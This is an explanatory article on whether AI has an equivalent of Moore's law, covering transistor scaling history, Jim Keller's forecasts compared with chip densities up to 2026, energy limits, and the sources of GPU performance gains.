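# Does Moore's law still hold in AI? Chips, deep-learning algorithms and methods that learn how to learn

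## What does Moore's law say, and what would its equivalent in AI be?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who described the trend in 1965 while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. It describes what the chip industry has managed to build, and no principle of physics requires the doubling. The trend has lasted so long that forecasters now look for similar doublings in the chips that AI systems run on, the methods that train those systems, and the methods that search for better training methods.

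### Moore's two papers

Moore's original claim was about cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) explains that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the same silicon and package. But a more crowded circuit is also more likely to contain a flaw, and past some point the rejects cost more than the crowding saves. There is therefore a number of components per chip at which each costs least. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much to make. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975. He based this bold forecast on little evidence. The Computer History Museum's page *1965* reports that he drew his line through five points, from 1959 to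 1964.

Ten years later, at Intel, Moore broke the trend down into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The number of components on a chip had doubled every year since 1959, which made sixteen doublings, or an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 had to come from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that gave less of the surface to wiring and to the gaps between components. The best memory chips already packed their components nearly as tightly as the line width allowed, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from better packing. Area and line width alone would have doubled the count about every 1.7 years. Moore estimated that by the end of the decade the count would double every two years, and this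 became the lasting version of the law.

The 1965 figure is the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, while the 1975 curve shows the number on the most complex chips manufacturers had released.

Many people quote a third figure, 18 months. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) attributes it to Moore in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, but it does not appear in Moore's 1975 paper. The investor Steve Jurvetson (2024), in *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years*, says that Moore never gave this figure and calls it a blend of Moore's two predictions. Computer speed did, however, double about every 18 months for a long time.

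### Why people read the law as "computers get faster"

Adding transistors does not by itself make a computer faster, but for about three decades more transistors came with more speed because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when a designer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor κ. The current falls by a factor of κ, and so does the capacitance, the amount of charge that a circuit must move per volt each time it switches. The delay of a circuit is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current, so the circuit switches κ times as fast. Power, which is voltage times current, falls by a factor of κ², and so does the area of the circuit. Power per unit of area therefore stays the same, and a chip with many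 more circuits is no harder to cool.

The US National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ between chip generations. Since 1.4² is about 2, each generation in theory offered twice as many circuits in the same area, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same power and roughly the same cost. In practice, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and chips ran hotter than the theory predicts even after voltages began to fall again. Buyers still got most of the benefit. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the performance of a single processor rose about 10,000-fold over the last two decades of the twentieth century without much increase in cost or power. This is equivalent to a hundredfold gain per decade, or a doubling every 18 months.

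Dennard and colleagues had already noticed the problem that would end this scaling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because it does not change how steeply the current drops as the gate voltage falls, which depends on temperature. The National Research Council found that by 2004 designers could no longer keep cutting the voltage as they shrank transistors, and *Computing beyond Moore's Law* (2015) also dates the end of Dennard scaling to that year. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so once the voltage stopped falling, faster clocks made chips hotter, and an ordinary computer can remove only a few hundred watts of heat per chip. The council put the growth of single-processor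 performance after 2004 at about twofold per decade, down from a hundredfold.

Transistor counts kept rising at the old pace. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip to run in parallel, and left programmers to divide the work among them. Much ordinary software is hard to divide this way, but the arithmetic of neural networks is very easy to divide. That is why, as Jurvetson notes, the lead in this field passed from Intel's processors to the GPU, a programmable chip originally built for graphics that does many simple calculations at once. So Moore's law in the strict sense continued to hold after the popular version failed, and AI was among the uses that could still benefit.

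### Kurzweil's broader version

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) treated Moore's law as one part of a longer trend. He plotted the calculating speed that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 machines across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off as it nears its limits. In Kurzweil's account, a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, and the joined curves make one long exponential. He also found that growth sped up, with the speed $1,000 bought doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019 and three-dimensional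 circuits to continue the trend.

Nordhaus checked the long history with a larger set of 235 price observations. He found that until the 1940s computing improved by around 3 percent a year, about as fast as the rest of the economy. Improvement sped up around 1944. From 1945 to 1980 the cost of a computation halved about every 22 months, although during a slow stretch in the 1970s halving took about three years. After 1980 the cost halved about every 13 months. These figures support Kurzweil on the post-war decades and the speed-up after 1980, but not on a smooth exponential reaching back to 1890.

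In his update of Kurzweil's chart, Jurvetson claims a 10²¹-fold improvement over 128 years, an average of one doubling about every 22 months. The newest points are GPUs and ASICs, chips designed for one kind of task such as neural-network arithmetic, and the last point is a prediction for 2026. The chart shows only the best machine of each period and leaves out thousands of others. That is a fair way to draw a frontier, but it makes the broad law hard to refute, because whenever one kind of hardware stops improving, the line moves to another.

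Kurzweil's mathematical model assumes that computing power grows with knowledge of how to build computers, and that more powerful computers add to that knowledge faster. This loop alone produces exponential growth. To make growth faster than exponential, he also assumes that spending on computing grows exponentially. The acceleration therefore comes from rising spending, which matters for any argument built on the model.

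### How a neural network learns

To find an AI equivalent of Moore's law, we need to know what could double in AI. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network built to predict the next word of a text might receive "the cat sat on the", put those words through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produce a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. A training program compares each prediction with the word that follows, computes for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made that word more likely, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of words. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers, where each layer works on the output of the one before.

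A network's architecture is its layers and how they connect. In the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the calculation for each word can directly use all the words before it.

The loss measures how wrong the network is. For next-word prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, nine tenths gives 0.11, and certainty gives zero.

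The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, multiplies each weight's gradient by a small number and subtracts the result from the weight. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. If the weight is 0.80, the gradient is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.1, the new weight is 0.75.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. Training compute is the total number of FLOP it takes to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per weight per word of training text. By this rule, training a small model with a billion weights on 20 billion words takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 33 hours at full speed.

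When researchers train networks of one kind with more and more compute, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. They call the formula for that curve a scaling law:

L = k·C^(-a)

Here C is training compute and L is the reducible error, the part of the loss that better training can remove. Some loss always remains because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The constants k and a come from fitting the formula to measured results. If a is 0.05, to take a round number, ten times the compute multiplies L by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, an 11 percent cut. Halving the error takes 2^(1/a) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. AI developers care so much about anything that keeps doubling because error falls this slowly as compute grows.

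The formula also gives a way to measure improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same error as an older one with 1/g of the compute, then g is its compute-equivalent gain, and the new curve is L = k·(g·C)^(-a). With a = 0.05 again, a gain of 2 lowers the error by only 3.4 percent at equal compute, so small mistakes in measuring the error can lead to large mistakes in estimating the gain.

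### Three levels of doubling

People claim a doubling in AI at three levels. The lowest is chips, where the quantity said to double may be transistors per chip, FLOP per second, or price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys). These can grow at different rates. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the price-performance of AI chips rose by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after adjusting for inflation and weighting each chip by what buyers spent on it.

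Deep-learning algorithms are the next level up. Better architectures, optimisers and training methods let a developer reach the same error with less compute. The natural measure of this progress is the compute-equivalent gain. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, algorithmic efficiency doubles in the same time.

Meta-learning, the level above both, uses procedures that improve learning procedures. For example, a program might try thousands of candidate optimisers on small networks and keep the one that trains them fastest, so that engineers can use it on large ones. It is less settled what should double here. One option is to measure how far the discovered optimiser beats those that people designed, which is another compute-equivalent gain. A stronger requirement would be that the doubling time for algorithms gets shorter because machines do some of the improving.

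Comparing the levels requires converting between doubling times and yearly growth factors. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, and a quantity that grows by a factor of f a year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln f months. Epoch AI's 49 percent a year (f = 1.49) is therefore a doubling about every 21 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in a decade |
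|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 32× |
| 18 months | 1.59× | about 100× |
| 12 months | 2× | 1,024× |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 32,768× |

A modest change in doubling time makes a large difference over a decade. When Moore lengthened his from one year to two in 1975, the expected growth over ten years fell from a thousandfold to 32-fold. Gains from chips and algorithms multiply, provided that neither figure already includes part of the other. If better chips double performance every two years and better algorithms double it every eight months, performance grows fourfold a year (1.41 × 2.83), which means it doubles every six months.

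### Four tests for a Moore's law of AI

A fast-growing quantity counts as an equivalent of Moore's law only if it means the same thing at the end of the series as at the beginning. A count of transistors comes close to meeting this standard. FLOP per second is less consistent, because chip makers can raise it by lowering the precision (the number of bits that store each number), and an operation on 8-bit numbers takes less work than one on 32-bit numbers. Scores on AI benchmarks are even less consistent, since researchers replace the tests when models master them.

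The growth must also be steady, which only a long series can show. By 1975, Moore's series covered sixteen doublings. Epoch AI's price-performance series covers twelve quarters, fewer than two doublings, and slowing growth fits it almost as well as steady growth.

A harder test is whether the growth would continue if inputs stayed constant. If a quantity doubles only because companies double their spending, it will stop growing when their spending does. Epoch AI estimates, for instance, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far more than the 1.49-fold a year that improvements in compute per dollar would explain. Moore's law has never strictly passed this test either. Moore wrote in 1965 that higher manufacturing yields required no new fundamental research, "only the engineering effort", but engineering effort is also an input.

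Chips also have a known limit on how narrow their lines can be. In 1975 Moore could identify that limit as the atomic structure of matter and judge that his industry was still far from it. The chip designer Jim Keller argues that the industry still hasn't reached it. For algorithms, nobody has worked out the least compute that could teach a network a given skill, so a long run of halvings in the compute required doesn't show how many are left.

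## Is Jim Keller right that chips are not yet at their physical limit?

The chip designer Jim Keller is right that transistors can still shrink, but since 2020 they have mostly shrunk much more slowly than he forecast. He made his case in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley (on 18 September 2019, according to the news site HEXUS), and in a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

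At the time, Keller was a senior vice president at Intel, where he ran a silicon engineering group of about 10,000 people. He had earlier worked on processors at Digital Equipment, AMD, Apple and Tesla. *Jim Keller Becomes CTO at Tenstorrent* (Cutress, 2021) dates his time at Intel from April 2018 to June 2020. Intel had an obvious interest in his argument, because it was Moore's own company and, as HEXUS noted, seemed stuck in 2019 on variations of one old manufacturing process. Keller joked in his talk that joining "the Moore's law company" would have been a poor career move if the law were dead.

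Keller's stake in the claim has changed since then. In 2021 he moved to Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips and pays others to manufacture them, and he became its chief executive in 2023. Tenstorrent posted the talk on its website as *Moore's Law is Not Dead w/ Jim Keller* (2021), but it can choose among manufacturers and so has less reason to defend any of them. Zuhair's *'Iconic' Chip Expert Jim Keller Says Intel Is Being Considered* reports that Keller was talking to Intel, TSMC, Samsung and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus about future chips, and that he thought Intel still had a lot to do.

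### Thousands of curves that flatten

Keller argued that making transistors smaller takes thousands of improvements in optics, chemistry, metallurgy and circuit design, which start at different times. Each follows an S-curve like the ones Kurzweil drew for whole technologies. While some flatten, others are still on the steep part, and together they have produced exponential progress. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Jim Keller*, he called this a "cascade of diminishing return curves". He argued that people who announce the end of Moore's law usually have only one technique in mind. An expert who works on that technique sees its curve flatten and concludes that the whole trend is over.

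The Berkeley talk gives several examples, according to a machine-made transcript posted on GitHub (rencryptofish, 2021, *jim keller*). One is lithography, the printing of circuits with light. The printed details shrank exponentially while the industry cut the light's wavelength only from 436 to 193 nanometres. The wavelength had looked like a firm limit, because light blurs details smaller than its wavelength. Engineers got past it partly by distorting the mask, the stencil that shapes the light, so that the blurred image came out right. By the end, the mask for a plain X looked nothing like an X. Manufacturers then switched to extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and could print patterns more directly again.

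Flash memory went through a similar change. Manufacturers first stacked finished memory chips and joined them with wires, up to 16 in a package. When that became too complicated, they stacked layers of memory cells within each chip instead, and by 2019 they had reached 128 layers.

This explains why so many predictions that the law would end were wrong. For most of his career, Keller heard that it had 10 to 15 years left, and he eventually stopped worrying about it. But we can't work out from the argument how many curves remain. Dennard scaling also lasted about three decades, and it ended when leakage stopped designers from lowering the voltage, whatever else they improved. Even the abstract of Keller's talk, reprinted in insideHPC's *Moore's Law is Not Dead*, says that transistor performance and power already show diminishing returns.

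Keller also had a manager's reason to expect transistor counts to keep growing. He worried most that Moore's law would continue while his designers believed it was dead, leaving them unprepared for the extra transistors. Some Intel groups had doubled their design teams when the transistor count doubled, because their tools had not improved. The risk of being unprepared is a good reason to plan for more transistors, but it isn't evidence that they will arrive.

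### How far is a transistor from the size of an atom?

Keller said a modern transistor measures roughly 1,000 atoms in each direction and that quantum effects appear at around 2 to 10 atoms. At that scale, electrons tunnel through barriers that should stop them, so the transistor no longer switches off properly. A transistor 10 atoms on a side would be 100 times smaller in each direction and take up a millionth of the volume.

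Density, however, is the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Unless manufacturers stack transistors in layers, only two of the three dimensions count, and shrinking a transistor from 1,000 atoms wide to 10 raises density by a factor of 10,000. The starting width of 1,000 atoms is also generous. In 2020 the densest process of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, packed about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about 7,250 square nanometres per transistor, or a square 85 nanometres wide. Silicon atoms are on average about 0.27 nanometres apart, so the square is a little over 300 atoms wide. Shrinking it to 10 atoms would raise density about a thousandfold, or ten doublings.

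Much of that room is hard to use, because a transistor needs contacts and insulation as well as a gate, the electrode that switches it. The magazine Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that the shortest workable gate in silicon is 4 to 5 nanometres. Below that length, switching takes so little energy that heat alone can flip the transistor at random. Other materials could allow shorter gates, and researchers at Tsinghua University claim to have made one 0.34 nanometres long, but making a single device in a laboratory is much easier than putting billions on a chip.

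Keller asked Intel's engineers for a path to 100 times as many transistors per square millimetre. Two or three weeks later (his accounts differ), they came back with a path to 50 times as many, and he asked them to keep looking. On a flat chip, a hundredfold gain over TSMC's 2020 process would leave each transistor a square 8.5 nanometres wide, which is hardly enough for the shortest gate and its contacts. Intel's path to 50 therefore relied on stacking. It started with spacing existing transistors more closely and a new transistor shape worth about a factor of two, then moved on to building transistors on top of each other, bonding wafers and stacking chips.

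Keller is right that present transistors are far larger than atoms, but his larger numbers depend on building upwards, where heat and cost matter more than the size of an atom.

### The forecast and the chips of 2026

Keller's forecast is specific enough to test. In a passage that AI Podcast Clips' *Moore's Law is Not Dead (Jim Keller)* also transcribes, he put the current pace at a shrink factor of about 0.6 every two years. Each transistor then takes up 0.6 of its former area, and density rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The doubling time is:

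2 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.6) = 2.7 years

At the pace set by Keller's shrink factor, a hundredfold gain in density takes 18 years, compared with 13 if density doubles every two years. Keller's estimate of "10 or 15 years" is too short for a hundredfold gain at his pace, but about right for the fiftyfold gain his engineers had found, which takes 15 years. From 2020 to 2026, density should have risen about 4.6-fold at his pace, or 8-fold if it doubled every two years.

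Process names are no help in checking this, because "2 nanometres" is a label and no longer the size of any part. A contributor to the chip forum SemiWiki instead calculated the density of several processes with one formula, named after Mark Bohr of Intel. In simplified form it is:

density = 1.48 / (H × G)

H is the height of a standard cell, the ready-made block designers use to build logic circuits, and G is the distance from one gate to the next. TSMC's N5 process of 2020 has cells 210 nanometres high and gates 51 nanometres apart, which gives 138 million transistors per square millimetre. N2, which TSMC put into mass production in December 2025, has cells 130 nanometres high and gates 48 nanometres apart. Its density is 237 million transistors per square millimetre, a 1.7-fold gain in nearly six years. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives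 a similar figure for N2, 236 million.

The research firm TechInsights has a higher estimate for N2, 313 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. That would be 2.3 times the same N5 figure, but the comparison probably overstates the gain because the two estimates use different methods. By either estimate, TSMC's density has been doubling only every five to eight years. All these estimates are for the densest cells available, and real processors also use larger, faster ones.

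The formula also shows that most of the gain came from cell height, which fell by 38 percent, while the distance between gates fell by only 6 percent. This fits Keller's view that as one source of improvement slows, another takes over, but the two together produced a much smaller gain than he expected.

Intel did better, almost matching Keller's pace with a 2.7-fold gain in density in about four years. Intel 7, the process used for its new chips in 2021, reached 60 million transistors per square millimetre with its tall, high-performance cells, and 18A reaches 164 million with its taller cells. But Intel was catching up after a long delay, and 18A is still less dense than N2 by every estimate here.

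A commenter on the chip site Angstronomics gives a density of 136.5 million transistors per square millimetre for Samsung's 4LPE process, which arrived 16 months after N5. TechInsights estimates 231 million for SF2, which Samsung brought into production in 2025. The resulting 1.7-fold gain is probably too high, since TechInsights' figures are well above those from Bohr's formula.

Memory cells have shrunk even less. Processors keep the data that must be available fastest in SRAM, an on-chip memory that usually takes six transistors per bit. SemiWiki gives the SRAM cell size of TSMC's 2018 7-nanometre generation as 0.0270 square micrometres. The encyclopedia article *2 nm process* lists 0.0175 for TSMC's N2 and 0.021 for Intel's 18A. TSMC's cell density has therefore risen only 1.5-fold in more than seven years.

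Complete memory arrays, which include the circuits for reading and writing, have also become denser, from 25 megabits per square millimetre at 7 nanometres to 38.1 at N2. PhoneArena's *Intel and TSMC's latest advanced nodes compete* reports the same density for Intel's 18A as for N2, although 18A's memory cell is larger.

| Change | Years (rounded) | Measured gain | Gain at Keller's pace | Gain with doubling every two years |
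|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC logic, N5 to N2 | 6 | 1.7× | 4.6× | 8× |
| Intel logic, Intel 7 to 18A | 4 | 2.7× | 2.8× | 4× |
| Samsung logic, 4LPE to SF2 | 4 | 1.7× | 2.8× | 4× |
| TSMC memory cell, 7 nm to N2 | 7.5 | 1.5× | 6.8× | 13× |

The slow progress of memory matters for AI because a processor has to wait for data stored elsewhere. In *Jim Keller*, an interview with Ward-Foxton (2026), Keller says that fast AI calculation needs enough SRAM to hold the data and results, and he treats running AI models as mainly a problem of memory and networking. If SRAM hardly shrinks, putting more of it on a chip leaves less area for arithmetic.

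### What manufacturers plan to build by 2030

Keller did correctly predict the next transistor design, gate-all-around. In the oldest design, the gate lies on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. In a FinFET, the standard design of the 2010s, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel consists of stacked thin wires or sheets, with the gate wrapped around each. The more fully the gate surrounds the channel, the less current leaks when the switch is off, so the gate can be shorter. Stacking more sheets also lets the transistor carry more current without taking up more of the chip's surface.

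Samsung introduced this design in 2022, but too few of its chips worked, and the process was used only for niche purposes such as cryptocurrency mining. Intel and TSMC followed in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

Chipmakers can also raise density by moving wires instead of shrinking transistors. Chips have traditionally carried all their wires above the transistors, where thick power lines take up space that signal wires could use. Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the other side of the silicon. Intel's 18A process already does this, and TSMC will add it with its A16 process. The density gain comes only once, though, and TSMC expects just 7 to 10 percent over the comparable version of N2. The extra manufacturing steps may also cost too much for phone chips, so TSMC will keep offering processes without backside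 power delivery.

Manufacturers can also print finer patterns. The smallest detail a lithography machine can print is roughly:

k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k covers all the techniques involving masks and chemicals. High-NA machines use the same extreme ultraviolet light but raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest detail 40 percent smaller. If everything on a chip shrank in proportion, density would rise 2.8-fold. Intel plans to introduce these machines with its 14A process but promises only a 1.3-fold gain in density, which suggests that printing is no longer the main obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC has no plans to use them before 2030. According to Asterisk, Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's roadmap organisation, predicts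 that photolithography will reach its limits around 2029.

| Process | Manufacturer | Planned mass production | Promised density gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | TSMC | 2027 | 1.07–1.10× over N2P |
| SF1.4 | Samsung | 2027 | not stated |
| 14A | Intel | about 2028 | 1.3× over 18A |
| A14 | TSMC | 2028 | 1.23× over N2 (logic) |
| A13 | TSMC | 2029 | 1.06× over A14 |

TSMC (2026) promises that A13 will take up 6 percent less area than A14. The two steps from N2 to A13 raise logic density about 1.3-fold in around four years, whereas Keller's pace would raise it 2.8-fold. If TSMC keeps to its plan, density will have risen about 2.2-fold between 2020 and 2029, compared with tenfold at Keller's pace.

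The plans may well slip. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026) notes that A16 has already moved from late 2026 to 2027. Intel cancelled its 20A process in 2024 and doesn't expect the yield of 18A, the share of chips that work, to reach the best industry level until 2027.

Keller's path to a 50-fold increase included stacking, so a fair test should count it. One method stacks the two kinds of transistor that logic circuits need instead of placing them side by side. Asterisk expects this to double density, but none of the processes that Tom's Hardware lists through 2029 includes it. Another method bonds finished chips together, and TSMC plans to offer this for two A14 chips in 2029. Two layers of A14 would hold about 4.2 times as many transistors per square millimetre as a single layer of N5, which is less than half the increase that Keller's pace requires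 by then.

Manufacturers can also put more silicon in one package. TSMC already joins chips side by side over an area 5.5 times the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It plans to reach 14 times that area in 2028, enough for about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and 40 times in 2029. The number of transistors per package can therefore keep multiplying even if density stops rising. But each added square millimetre needs more silicon, power and cooling, so this differs from the progress Moore described.

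### Energy and heat

Physics also sets a lower limit on the energy that computing uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Keller said in 2019 that computers had just reached a watt per teraflop, or 10⁻¹² joules per operation, which is 350 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. But each operation erases many bits, perhaps thousands, so the real gap is closer to a factor of a hundred thousand.

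Ordinary transistors can't close that gap, because a switch must also resist thermal noise. In a simple model, noise flips a switch with probability e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy that holds it in place. At Landauer's limit this probability is one half, which makes the switch useless. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, performs about 3 × 10²⁷ switching operations a year. To limit errors to about one a year, E must be about 63 kT, some 90 times Landauer's limit.

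To send a bit, a chip charges a wire, which takes an energy of about C × V², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. A wire one micrometre long has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 femtofarads, so charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 34,000 times Landauer's limit. The practical limit on energy in CMOS, the technology used in nearly all of today's chips, therefore depends on wire length and voltage. Halving the voltage would save three quarters of this energy, but leakage makes the voltage hard to lower. Answering a question at Berkeley, Keller said that his roadmap assumed little improvement in voltage or clock speed.

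He was more confident about power in general. In the late 1990s a supercomputer needed about a megawatt per teraflop, so he counted a millionfold improvement in 20 years. He didn't specify the numerical precision for either figure, and some of the gain probably came from calculating with shorter numbers.

Stacking saves energy but makes heat harder to remove. Keller compared a stacked chip to a tall building, where any two rooms are closer together than in a single-storey building with the same floor space. The shorter wires use less energy per bit, but all the layers have to release their heat through the same surface. TSMC says that A14 will use up to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed. With 1.23 times as many transistors per square millimetre, one layer of A14 would then give off about 0.86 times as much heat per square millimetre as N2, and two stacked layers would give off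 about 1.7 times as much.

Flash memory can have more than a hundred layers because its cells hold data without power and only a few of them are active at a time. Much more of a processor is active at once, so it produces more heat. Asterisk suggests that heat may limit even stacks of ordinary working memory to 12 layers. Keller admitted that the industry was running into the limits of heat removal just as it learned to stack chips properly. He expected engineers to find ways around this but gave no figure for how many layers of logic they could cool.

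### Cost, and the argument between Nvidia and Intel

Moore's 1965 paper was about the cheapest way to make a component, and the case against Keller is strongest on cost. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of finished silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. If TSMC's A14 is 23 percent denser than N2, its transistors will be cheaper only if its silicon costs less than 23 percent more per square millimetre. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) argues that the cost of silicon is now rising faster than density. Hutcheson, an industry analyst, championed the law for more than 40 years, so his view carries some weight.

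Asterisk puts the turning point much earlier. It reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation, and has risen since, based on figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies. AI computing kept getting cheaper even so, as Epoch AI found that the price-performance of AI chips was still rising. If transistors were no longer getting cheaper, that gain had to come from using them better or from changing what counted as an operation.

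Keller rejected the cost argument in both 2019 and 2020. He said chip factories had warned him for about 30 years that the next transistors would cost more, but they never did, because manufacturers simplified each process once they had it working. He added that the raw materials cost almost nothing and that nearly all the expense is in the equipment, which gets cheaper once engineers know how to build it. This is a fair objection to estimates made when a process is new, but it conflicts with the consultancy's figures, which show no fall in cost for most of the decade before he spoke.

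The best-known opponent of Keller's view is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs. Sims reports in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead* that Huang has declared the law dead many times since 2017, including in 2022, when customers complained about the prices of Nvidia's new graphics cards. If transistors no longer get cheaper, a faster chip with more of them will cost more, so he was also defending his prices. Keller said at Berkeley that he found Huang's position puzzling, since Nvidia's whole business depends on bigger and faster GPUs.

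Pat Gelsinger, then the chief executive of Intel, said in a talk at MIT that the "golden age" of Moore's law was over but that the law still held, with doubling now taking about three years instead of two. That is close to the 2.7 years implied by Keller's shrink factor. Gelsinger also expected Intel to go from 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion by the end of the decade. Intel can get part of the way there by putting more silicon in each package.

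Huang and Gelsinger disagree partly because they mean different things by Moore's law. Huang was talking about what buyers get for their money, and the cost figures support him. Gelsinger was talking about the number of transistors, which is still growing. But even his doubling every three years is faster than TSMC's density growth since 2020, and much faster than the growth it has announced through 2029.

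Since moving to Tenstorrent, Keller has had to buy silicon. After the company raised $1.5 billion in October 2026, he told Bloomberg Television that the money would not last several years, partly because prices for flash storage and silicon in general had risen a lot, according to Financiarul's *Jim Keller explică de ce finanțarea Tenstorrent nu acoperă mai mulți ani*. Strong demand for AI hardware can raise prices even when manufacturing costs don't change, so his remark doesn't settle the argument about cost per transistor.

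## How much faster have GPUs become, and where did the gains come from?

The headline speeds that Nvidia advertises for its data-centre GPUs increased 400-fold between 2017 and 2026, doubling about every 12.5 months. Speeds for calculations with 16-bit numbers, which all of these chips can do, increased 32-fold, doubling about every 22 months. Most of the difference comes from counting operations on shorter numbers, and chip designers can't shorten the numbers much further.

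### Why neural networks suit GPUs

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which splits into sums that don't depend on each other. Suppose a layer has three inputs, 4, 5 and 1, and two outputs. If the weights for one output are 2, 1 and 0, its value is 2×4 + 1×5 + 0×1 = 13. If the weights for the other are 1, 3 and 2, its value is 1×4 + 3×5 + 2×1 = 21. Neither sum uses the other's result, so two processors can calculate them at the same time. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 4,096 such sums for each word. Processing 1,000 words at once therefore requires about four million sums, which can be divided among many processors.

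Handling many words together also saves energy, because the chip can read a weight from memory once and use it for every word. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gives energy figures for an older manufacturing process. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one such number takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip and 5 from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits.

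### Huang's law

Huang's law is the claim that GPUs' AI performance improves much faster than Moore's law predicts. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of a "new law" at a company conference in 2018. He said that Nvidia's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law, as reported in The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang’s Law*, the magazine IEEE Spectrum then coined the name.

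A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 13 months. Huang's figure for Moore's law is based on the popular 18-month version, since doubling every two years gives only a 5.7-fold gain in five years. He also compared a program's speed with a transistor count, and a program can run faster because someone rewrote it.

The best-known evidence for the law is a chart that Dally showed in 2023. It covers inference, which means running a trained network to get answers. The K20X, a GPU from 2012, performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 of 2022 performed 4,000 trillion. That is about a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, or a doubling every 12 months. But the K20X figure is for operations on 32-bit numbers, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and applies only when half of the network's weights are zero.

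### What made one chip 1,000 times as fast

Dally divides the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000. A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the chart to Nvidia's B200, which can perform 20,000 trillion operations per second, and added a factor for the larger area of silicon.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100, 2012–2022 | K20X to B200, 2012–2024 | What remains |
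|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× | at most two halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
| Instructions that do more | 12.5× | 12.5× | about 1.2× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× | slower gains in density |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× | depends on the data |
| More silicon | none | 2× | more, for more money and power |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

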